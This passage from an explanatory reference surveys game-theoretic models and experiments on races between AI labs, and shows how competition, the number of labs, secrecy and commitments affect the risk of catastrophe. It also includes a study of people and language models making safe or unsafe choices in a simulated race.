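In the model, labs' choices depend on how sensitive they believe the contest is to differences in capability. If they overestimate how much a little more capability improves their chance of winning, they give up safety for very little. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that hype about rapid progress can itself add to the risk.

### An experiment in which falling behind led to risk

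In a simple contest, a leader and a laggard equally far from their rivals give up equally much for safety, and discouragement should make laggards more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that laggards were instead less careful.

Of the 471 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose Safe (1 step forward) or Unsafe (1.5 steps). Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

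Only winners risked losing all their earnings from the race, and the risk depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The table compares people's behavior with the predictions of an evolutionary model. The expected earnings are for two players who always make the same choice.

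| Maximum risk | Earnings if both play Safe | Earnings if both play Unsafe | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often. A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

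In this game, a near tie undermines safety. Against someone who always plays Safe, a player can play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, this strategy earns an expected 99 units in a nine-round race, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. So when this strategy is available, it is never an equilibrium for both players to always play Safe.

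The finding in the title is much less secure. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned tests had failed, and it depends on what happened in the previous round. From their fullest regression, one can work out how a lead of one step changes a player's odds of choosing Unsafe:

| Previous round | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 0.92 |
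| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | 1.23 |

Being behind is associated with more Unsafe choices in the first two rows and fewer in the last two. The first figure is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice of the game. In a simpler regression where position has the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the effect was too small to be reliable.

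The near-tie account may explain this pattern after all. Suppose the current round is the last and the opponent will play Safe with probability $q$. Choosing Unsafe then adds this much to a player's expected prize, before any risk of losing it:

| Position | Gain from choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Level | 50 |
| Half a step behind | $50q$ |
| Half a step ahead | $50(1-q)$ |
| A full step or more apart | 0 |

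The gain is largest at a tie, as in other contests. A player who is just behind can catch up only if the opponent plays Safe, while a player who is just ahead needs to speed up only if the opponent plays Unsafe. In the experiment, players tended to copy each other, so a player who had chosen Safe could expect the opponent to do the same. That gives a laggard more reason to choose Unsafe than a leader has. After a player chooses Unsafe, the leader has more reason to choose it again. The signs in all four rows of the previous table fit this reasoning, but that isn't strong evidence, because the explanation came after the results and players never knew when a round was the last.

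Another possible explanation is that losers faced no risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to a winner's chance of losing more than 100 units. A player who is sure to lose does not face that risk and still earns the extra 1.4. But if this were the main reason, leaders should have been more careful than laggards in all four rows. A shared catastrophe would harm losers too, though a company close to bankruptcy might, like a losing player, feel that it had little left to lose.

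Players may have been reacting to their opponents' moves rather than to their own position. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In the regression without interactions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent. Players usually fall behind because their opponent has been choosing Unsafe, so a player reacting to more than the opponent's last move may appear to be reacting to the gap. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions do not isolate causes.

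Theory also allows for reckless laggards. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A state that dreads its rival's victory may therefore take risks even when it is far behind, while a company that only wants the larger market share would not.

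### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, put language models into the same game. Seven models each produced 60 records of play against a copy of themselves. Over the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe this often:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
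| Gemini models | 73–83% |

The players responded in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which matched the evolutionary prediction more closely than people's choices did. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fit one of two.

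In the same research, three, four or five copies of a model raced each other. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano as an executive with a strong taste for risk, the order reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those in last place.

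This reversal may occur simply because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. The leaders then look reckless even if being ahead doesn't change how anyone plays. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

The models may also have had trouble following the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. That result doesn't directly apply to the seven models in the table, which are different, but their choices did depend heavily on wording. In the five tested for this, changing the described executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. This sensitivity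 is a reason to be cautious about using such models as stand-ins for the managers of AI companies.

### How close the race is

The price of safety at a real lab depends on the gap to its nearest rival, and public data measure that gap poorly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. The top model's lead over the second shrank from 4.9 percent in 2023 to 0.7 percent in 2024. A 0.7 percent lead is about 10 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, so users preferred the leader's answer roughly 51 percent of the time.

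A 51 percent chance of pleasing a user looks like a near tie, but it doesn't measure a lab's chance of winning the race. The winner may be the lab with the most computing power or the most customers. The leading models have also changed since then.

Counting how often the top-scoring lab changes can also mislead. Suppose two labs both improve by 1 point a month, and lab B is always 2 points behind lab A. Each releases a model every six months, with A's releases falling halfway between B's. When B releases a model, A's latest one is three months old and therefore 3 points below A's current level. B takes the lead by 1 point, and A retakes it three months later. The lead among released models changes four times a year, even though A's current level is always higher than B's.

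Even perfect data on capability would not show what the labs believe, because each lab knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rivals'. A lab that is 20 points ahead in the first example but believes it is tied will act as if the price of a unit of safety is 4.0, when it is actually 0.5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind in the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built more missiles, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4, a tenth of the American total of 40.

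## Racing for a prize under a shared risk of catastrophe

A catastrophe would destroy the prize as well, which the price of safety has so far left out. Suppose a lab considers a shortcut, such as skipping a round of tests. Let $R$ be the risk of catastrophe without the shortcut, $\Delta R$ the risk it adds, $\Delta p$ the improvement in the lab's chance of winning, and $p$ its chance of winning afterwards. With a prize $P$, and a loss $v$ from a catastrophe apart from the prize, the shortcut pays if

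$$(1-R)\,P\,\Delta p \;>\; \Delta R\,(v + pP) .$$

The left side is the extra chance of winning, times the prize, times the chance that the lab survives to collect it. The right side is the added chance of crossing the threshold, $\Delta R$, times everything the lab would lose. $\Delta R$ is also the chance that keeping the precaution is decisive, so this is the rule for a safety investment applied to dropping a precaution.

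Suppose labs are racing for a prize of \$20 billion, a catastrophe would cost each of them \$10 billion, and the risk of one is already 10 percent. If two labs are level, a shortcut might raise one lab's chance of winning from 50 to 53 percent, which is worth \$540 million on average. Each added percentage point of risk costs that lab \$206 million on average, so it takes the shortcut unless that adds more than 2.6 points. For a lab far ahead, the same shortcut might raise the chance of winning only from 98.9 to 99 percent, which is worth \$18 million. Added risk also costs this lab more because it is almost certain to win the prize if there is no catastrophe, so it refuses the shortcut if that adds more than 0.06 points.

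When the labs are nearly tied close to the threshold, $\Delta p$ and $\Delta R$ are both large, and either can prevail.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies the same comparison to firms that develop a technology over time. A firm whose rival is not advancing keeps developing the technology as long as doing so raises its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard rate.

### Racing towards one unknown threshold

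Polborn applies this reasoning to $n$ labs that share one danger. Each lab chooses a level of recklessness $x$, for example how much it lets its AI do independently. More recklessness makes the AI a stronger competitor. If any lab exceeds the unknown critical level, it dooms them all. Otherwise, the labs compete for the prize under Tullock's rule, with recklessness as their capability and $r$ as the contest sensitivity.

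In equilibrium, all labs choose the same level of recklessness. Suppose two labs are at 10 and a third is at 8, with $r = 30$. The third lab has less than a 0.1 percent chance of winning. Moving up to 10 raises that chance to a third without adding any risk, because the other two labs have already set the risk. A lab below the top always has this reason to catch up. Since capability in the model comes only from recklessness, equally reckless labs are exactly tied.

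The common level depends only on the lab that wants the prize most. Suppose all labs are at $\hat{x}$ and lab $i$, which values the prize at $P_i$, considers jumping to a higher level $y$, where it would win with probability $p(y)$. With $R(x)$ for the risk at recklessness $x$, the jump pays if

$$P_i\left[(1-R(y))\,p(y) - \frac{1-R(\hat{x})}{n}\right] \;>\; v\,\bigl[R(y)-R(\hat{x})\bigr] .$$

Only $P_i$ differs between labs, so no lab wants to jump unless the keenest one does, and if it does, the others follow. Keenness depends on the ratio of prize to loss, so a lab can be the keenest because it values winning highly or because it has less to lose. A lab that underestimated the danger would have the same effect.

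For small changes, the condition for a common level to hold becomes

$$\frac{x f(x)}{1-R(x)} \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{rP}{v+P/n} ,$$

where $P$ is the keenest lab's prize and $f(x)$ is the probability density of the critical level. The left side is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when recklessness rises by 1 percent. If survival falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, for example, that is 2.

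The right side grows without limit as $r$ rises, but the left side does not. If the contest is sensitive enough, no level of recklessness below the maximum is an equilibrium, so every lab is maximally reckless even when the prize is tiny. Maximal recklessness by every lab is an equilibrium at any sensitivity, because a lab that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. Polborn focuses on the least risky equilibrium, as Hirshleifer did.

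### How much risk two labs accept

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to recklessness, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, and the contest sensitivity is 30. The left side of the condition is then $R/(1-R)$. With two labs, the right side is

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{30 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.05} \approx 0.71 ,$$

which gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe.

If the prize is worth a tenth of what a lab would lose in a catastrophe, the lab would accept at most a 1 in 11 risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into certain victory. In the race, both labs accept a 42 percent risk of catastrophe for even odds of winning, the same odds they would have if neither took any risk. But if both were completely safe, either could take almost the whole prize by being slightly reckless, and the other would then catch up.

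One lab that values the prize highly is enough to lead both labs to a high risk. Two labs that each valued the prize at a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe would stop at a risk of 7 percent. If one of them valued it at a tenth instead, both would go to 42 percent. Even a prize worth a thousandth of the loss could lead two labs to a 50 percent risk if the contest were much more sensitive, with a sensitivity of about 4,000. At that level, a lab with a 0.1 percent lead wins 98 percent of the time.

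The example assumes that labs know very little about where the critical level is. If that level is instead normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the same two labs would stop at 74, where the risk is 10 percent. With a standard deviation of 2, they would stop at 95, where the risk is 0.5 percent. So better knowledge of the threshold can make even a fierce race fairly safe, because the next step soon becomes too dangerous for anyone to take.

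Polborn also considers labs that have to pay for a more powerful and more dangerous technology. A high enough cost keeps labs from taking the maximum risk, and a lab that values the prize much less than its rivals may take less risk than they do.

### Ten labs and the temptation to jump

Polborn argues that the risk is highest with two labs, provided that the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. In the model, a single lab has no reason to take any risk, and adding a second starts the race. With more labs, a small increase in one lab's recklessness is less likely to decide whether it wins, but its loss from a catastrophe stays the same, since "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". In the example, his formula puts the risk at 42 percent with two labs and 21 percent with ten.

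But the formula ensures only that a vanishingly small increase in recklessness brings no gain. With ten labs at 21 percent, a lab that becomes 1 percent more reckless raises its chance of winning from 10 to 13 percent, which is worth slightly more than the added danger. If it becomes 10 percent more reckless, its chance rises to 66 percent and the risk to 23 percent, and its expected payoff improves by about 2 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. The other labs would have to respond, so 21 percent is not an equilibrium.

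The last column below applies Polborn's general test, which covers deviations of every size. These figures are a check made for this reference and do not appear in his paper.

| Number of labs | Risk according to the formula | Lowest risk at which no jump pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 34.4% |

The risk is still highest with two labs, but going from two to ten lowers it by only about 7 percentage points instead of 21. When there are two labs, each starts with a 50 percent chance of winning, so each further increase in recklessness adds less to that chance. When there are ten, each lab's starting chance is so low that a large increase in recklessness adds proportionally more than a small one.

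For other kinds of danger, more labs can be worse even in Polborn's model. Suppose that passing a certain level adds 7 percentage points of risk, that going further adds almost none, and that a lab that passes alone is nearly certain to win. The prize is again a tenth of the loss. If two labs both hold back, each expects 0.05. A lab that passed the level alone would expect only $0.93 \times 0.1 - 0.07 = 0.023$, so it holds back. With ten labs, holding back is worth only 0.01, so a lab does better by passing the level. Polborn's proof that two labs are always the worst case does not account for such jumps in risk.

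### Why other models find more labs more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn also co-wrote, with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms share a fixed pool of industry resources. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed instead of safety, which raises the risk of catastrophe if somebody builds the technology. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, each firm also shifts a larger share of its own resources to speed.

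When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the technology causes a catastrophe in which each firm loses 10, and that otherwise the winner gains 10. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 2. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 6, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects to lose only 4. Dziuda suggests that this is why firms keep racing. It could also explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely warn about the technology while building it.

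In Gan's model, each lab runs its own system and chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab's system destroys what all of them have at stake.

Let $V$ be the reduction in total hazard if all labs take one month longer. A lab that slows down alone reduces it by only $V/n$. It also gets its payoff a month later, which costs it a fraction $\delta$ of that payoff, and its rivals become more likely to win. It therefore accepts the delay only if

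$$V \;\ge\; n\delta + \kappa(n-1)\beta ,$$

where $\beta$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake and $\kappa$ is the contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^\kappa$. In Gan's calibration, that is about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5.

The right side rises with the number of labs because each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the hazard, and so ignores more of it, and because each has more rivals to take the prize from. With two, three and four labs, a lab accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 5.0, 8.3 and 10.6 percentage points, respectively. Research takes 11, 50 and 95 percent of computing power in these three cases, and the probability of catastrophe is 53, 75 and 81 percent.

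This version assumes that total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds as much hazard as each existing one, competitive pressure on each lab is greatest when there are three. With more than three, individual labs may slow down, but in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk still rises with the number of labs because more systems can fail.

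The disagreement comes down to what changes when another lab enters:

| Model | What another lab changes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Polborn | Adds a rival, but no danger at a given level of recklessness | Falls beyond two labs in his example |
| *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | Divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms | Rises |
| Gan, total hazard fixed | Makes each lab responsible for less of the hazard | Rises |
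| Gan, hazard per lab fixed | Adds another source of hazard | Rises in the cases calculated |

More teams usually add danger in the race of Armstrong and colleagues too, where only the winner's precautions matter.

Polborn's assumption fits a danger that depends on the technology itself. If AI of a certain kind can be controlled, ten labs can build it as safely as one. The assumption fits accidents or thefts at individual labs much less well, because each added lab is another place where they can happen.

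The assumption also explains how a small prize can lead to a large risk. Suppose each lab in the numerical example had its own independent threshold. A lab could then remove its part of the danger by being completely safe, and would lose at most the prize. It would therefore never accept more than a 1 in 11 chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk would be at most 17 percent with two labs and at most 61 percent with ten. With a single shared threshold, two labs can end up at 42 percent because neither can lower the risk alone.

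Resources may be fixed only in the short run, when labs compete for a limited supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers, so a new lab partly takes them from the others. Over several years, a new lab may attract new investment and enlarge the pool. In both Polborn's and Gan's models, the arrival of a second lab matters most. In Gan's calibration, the risk is 53 percent with two competing labs and 6 percent with a single lab, which would choose the same speed as an industry under one rule.

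### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan separates two reasons why labs go too fast. They want the prize, and they ignore the part of the risk that falls on others. The calculation covers three labs' progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

| What determines the labs' speed | Computing power for research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
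|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race for the prize, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Removing the effect of speed on the prize lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the effect of speed lowers the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of that reduction. The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds accepts three times as much of it for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

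Whether the contest or the ignored hazard contributes more to the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on how dangerous the technology is. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. If that chance is 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent.

The calibration is illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that labs put half their computing power into research. He then sets the contest sensitivity to the value that makes racing labs choose that share. If labs do choose such a speed, the model implies that impatience and ignored hazard alone are far too weak to explain it. Together they justify refusing a month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by less than 0.75 points, whereas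 the threshold in the race is 8.3 points. The model does not establish that AI labs will take 18 months, or that the contest is as sensitive as the fitted value implies.

This conclusion has limits. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and ignored hazard push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of the contest sensitivity makes labs settle at that speed. Gan's results also depend heavily on this sensitivity. Halving it lengthens the race to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49 percent, while doubling it shortens the race to 15 months and raises the risk to 81 percent.

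The common rule that gives the labs 69 months sets a research share of 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt, but the labs still finish because their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If a common rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the best one would give them 30 months and a 47 percent risk. Both rules maximise the labs' own expected payoffs. These payoffs exclude what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would gain from having the technology earlier.

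When safety research improves, labs race faster, which offsets part of the benefit. In the calibration, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed. But labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing labs would still face a 54 percent risk, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

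### Restraint by one lab

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

When one lab falls back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They have a better chance of the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but with fewer serious competitors, a head start can also improve their odds more. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than $n(n-2)$ times what a surviving lab has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, that multiple is zero, so the rival always slows. The multiple rises to 3 with three labs and 8 with four. The ratio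 in the calibration is exactly 3, so with three labs, a slight restraint gets no response.

Polborn's example shows an even sharper difference between one rival and several. If the two labs in his example choose their recklessness in turn, the first can do better than in the best simultaneous equilibrium, although he suggests that choosing in turn would leave only that equilibrium. If the first lab publicly commits to complete safety, it gives up the prize, and its rival can win with almost no risk. The first lab then gets 0, instead of an expected loss of 0.39 in the race. If it instead commits to a level with a 10 percent risk, the rival would go only to about 11 percent, which is enough to make the rival very likely to win.

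With three labs, however, if one gave up, the other two would still race each other. The lowest risk they could sustain would be 41.7 percent, slightly more than the 40.5 percent with all three in the race.

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn claim more generally that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Credibility is essential because, in the two-lab example, the restrained lab would gain by secretly jumping ahead of its rival once the rival has settled for a low risk.

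### Publishing every advance

Gan also considers an industry in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from the same frontier, so research no longer gives any of them a head start. There is still a prize, but each lab is equally likely to win it however fast it works.

Publication also stops labs from ignoring part of the hazard they create. If one of three labs does more research, it brings the shared frontier forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and it adds a third as much hazard. The lab now weighs all of that added hazard against the benefit of finishing earlier, as an industry planner would. Publication therefore leads to the same average research share as a common rule, 0.06 percent in the calibration, without anyone limiting research directly.

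The result depends on complete and immediate publication. A lab that waits six months to publish has a six-month head start, which in the calibration multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Research it never publishes gives it another reason to speed up. Gan also notes that rivals abroad could use the findings, a possibility the model leaves out. The hazard in the model is that developers lose control of AI, so it does not include the harm people could do deliberately with published capabilities.

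## Racing or pausing as rivals respond over time

In most of the races discussed so far, each lab chooses once, and its rivals can't respond. But real labs can change speed at any time, and they watch each other. A slowdown that would be futile in a single round may be worthwhile if it leads a rival to slow down too, and a lab may not benefit from speeding up if its rival will match it at once.

Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and they can change it at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed $g$, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the firms' capabilities are $k_i$ and $k_j$, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

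$$e^{\alpha k_i - \beta k_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0 .$$

Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's capability rises. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits for good, but it is possible only once the more capable firm passes the safety level. The hazard never falls as that firm moves further past the level, and the less capable firm adds no hazard of its own.

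### Two cutoffs

Suppose first that the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever capability exceeds safety, and that the firms are tied exactly at the safety level. If both race, their profits grow at the rate $\alpha - \beta$. If both pace, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and there is no risk. Pacing therefore costs them $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ in growth and saves them $\lambda$ in hazard. A hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a discount rate, so the two can be compared directly. Both firms prefer pacing if

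$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta) .$$

The second cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If that firm is in the lead, it can still avoid the hazard for a while by keeping to the speed of safety, until the rival catches up. This costs it $(1-g)\alpha$ in growth. There is no $\beta$ in the expression because the rival's progress hurts the firm equally either way. So racing stops being the best reply to racing when

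$$\lambda > (1-g)\alpha .$$

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
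| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at every stage |

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can keep the firms pacing forever. Either firm can race and guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get if both raced, since a slower rival only raises that payoff. In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still end up racing indefinitely.

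Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a year of development at full speed doubles a firm's profit, a year of its rival's development cuts that profit by a fifth, and safe development proceeds at half the maximum speed. Pacing becomes possible only when racing carries an annual risk of catastrophe of at least 21 percent, and racing remains an equilibrium up to a risk of 29 percent. If safe development proceeded at nine tenths of the maximum speed, these thresholds would fall to 4.6 and 6.7 percent.

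These are high risks for a company to accept, and in this model racing forever is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The firms don't count the public's losses, so they race anyway if the profits they earn sooner are worth more to them than the ones they lose later.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets the firms grow faster without taking risks. Gan's labs responded to more productive safety research by racing harder. The two results are compatible because Gan's model has no safe threshold, so labs that keep to the speed of safety are still in danger. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can remain an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard rises steadily with how far the firms are ahead of safety.

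Greater danger also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of a race.

### Pausing, pacing and giving up a lead

The pacing equilibrium doesn't require tied firms to slow down everywhere. In the example that Fudenberg and Koh use for the middle region, the hazard rises in proportion to distance, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Their formulas then give these rules for tied firms:

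| Capability relative to safety | What tied firms do |
|---|---|
| Below | Race, since there is no risk |
| Level | Advance at the speed of safety |
| Up to about 0.65 above | Pause until safety catches up |
| More than about 0.65 above | Race |

In the last row, where capability is 0.65 above the safety level, firms that paused would have only about a 7 percent chance of surviving until safety caught up, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. They would also forgo growth while they waited, so beyond that point they prefer to take what profits they can. An agreement to pause is therefore easier to sustain if it comes before capability is far above the safety level.

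When one firm is ahead, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader may wait for it. The follower won't slow down while it is behind, and its progress adds no danger until it passes the leader. Waiting loses the leader its advantage, but once the firms are level, the follower has a reason to stop.

Suppose the leader is at the safety level and the follower is 0.1 behind, so the leader earns about 35 percent more. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time. Meanwhile, the leader's progress offsets the follower's catching up, so the leader's profit stays constant. With a discount rate of 3, the leader's profit over this period is worth 0.150 times its initial profit rate, and each unit of value from the tie onwards is worth 0.549 today. Measured at the tie, a tied race is worth 0.345 and joint pacing is worth 0.4.

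| Leader | Follower after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Races | $0.150 + 0.549 \times 0.345 = 0.3396$ |
| Slows down | Paces | $0.150 + 0.549 \times 0.4 = 0.3699$ |

Slowing down alone is a mistake, but only a small one. It costs the leader about 0.005, while a follower that also slows down would bring it a gain of about 0.025 over racing. The leader should therefore wait if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the follower will pace after catching up. (This assumes that the leader can resume racing as soon as it finds out otherwise.)

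A leader with a larger lead loses more by waiting. In this example, a leader that earns more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival would do better to race for ever than to start waiting immediately, even if it were sure that the rival would then cooperate.

Once the firms are level and pacing, neither gains by pulling ahead, because the other will race to catch up. The leader would then have to keep racing to hold its lead, which is worth less to it than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simpler threat also works, in which both firms pace until one stops, and then both race for ever. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when the firms prefer pacing to racing.

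However, cooperation between firms is not always safe. In some cases within the middle region, firms can share the profits of a dangerous technology by taking turns running ahead of safety, and both can earn more this way than by pacing.

### When a rival's progress is hidden

These results depend on firms seeing each other's capability immediately. In practice, a lab may use a new model internally for months before the public or its rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag $L$ between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

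A firm that secretly races can build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival reacts. If the rival then races too, the first firm keeps that lead. It earns higher profits until a catastrophe occurs, so cheating is profitable if the rival takes long enough to react.

With the same $\alpha$, $\beta$, $g$ and discount rate as before, but a constant hazard, their formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can last:

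| Hazard | Longest lag | Cheat's profit relative to its rival's after that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1.1 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 2.5 times |
| 1 or more | any | any |

At a hazard of 0.6, the firms can't sustain pacing if one could gain even a 20 percent profit advantage by cheating in secret. At a hazard of 1, secrecy no longer matters, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival never reacted to cheating. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium however long a rival takes to react, even where firms could sustain pacing without the threat of retaliation.

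A lab can shorten the lag by showing a rival what it has built internally or by letting an outside evaluator report on it. But the assumption that undeployed systems pose no danger is doubtful, because a model can cause an accident inside the lab, or someone may steal it, before the public uses it. The same openness would then also help outsiders spot the danger.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

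In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are more likely to hold back when the danger is greater. David Tan, by contrast, concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a lab deploys.

Suppose a lab can deploy a powerful system now, at a cost of $I$. The system causes a catastrophe with probability $R$, which costs every lab $v$. Otherwise, the first lab to deploy wins a prize $P$ and the other gets nothing. The payoffs are

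$$\text{first: } (1-R)P - Rv - I, \qquad \text{second: } -Rv .$$

The term $Rv$ appears in both, so it cancels. A lab wants to be first whenever $(1-R)P > I$, however large $v$ is.

Suppose the prize for deploying first is \$20 billion, the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent and deployment costs \$1 billion. If a catastrophe costs each lab \$30 billion, the lab that deploys first expects to lose \$11 billion and the other \$18 billion. If it costs each lab \$300 billion, they expect to lose \$173 billion and \$180 billion. Going first is \$7 billion better in both cases, so each lab would rather deploy than let the other go first, even though it expects to lose money.

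Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from \$2.5 billion to \$47.5 billion with the smaller catastrophe and up to \$452.5 billion with the larger one. The larger catastrophe raises the prize needed to justify the risk, which makes the same deployment a worse bet, but it doesn't make anyone deploy sooner. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms also race at a negative expected value, but only when there are enough of them.

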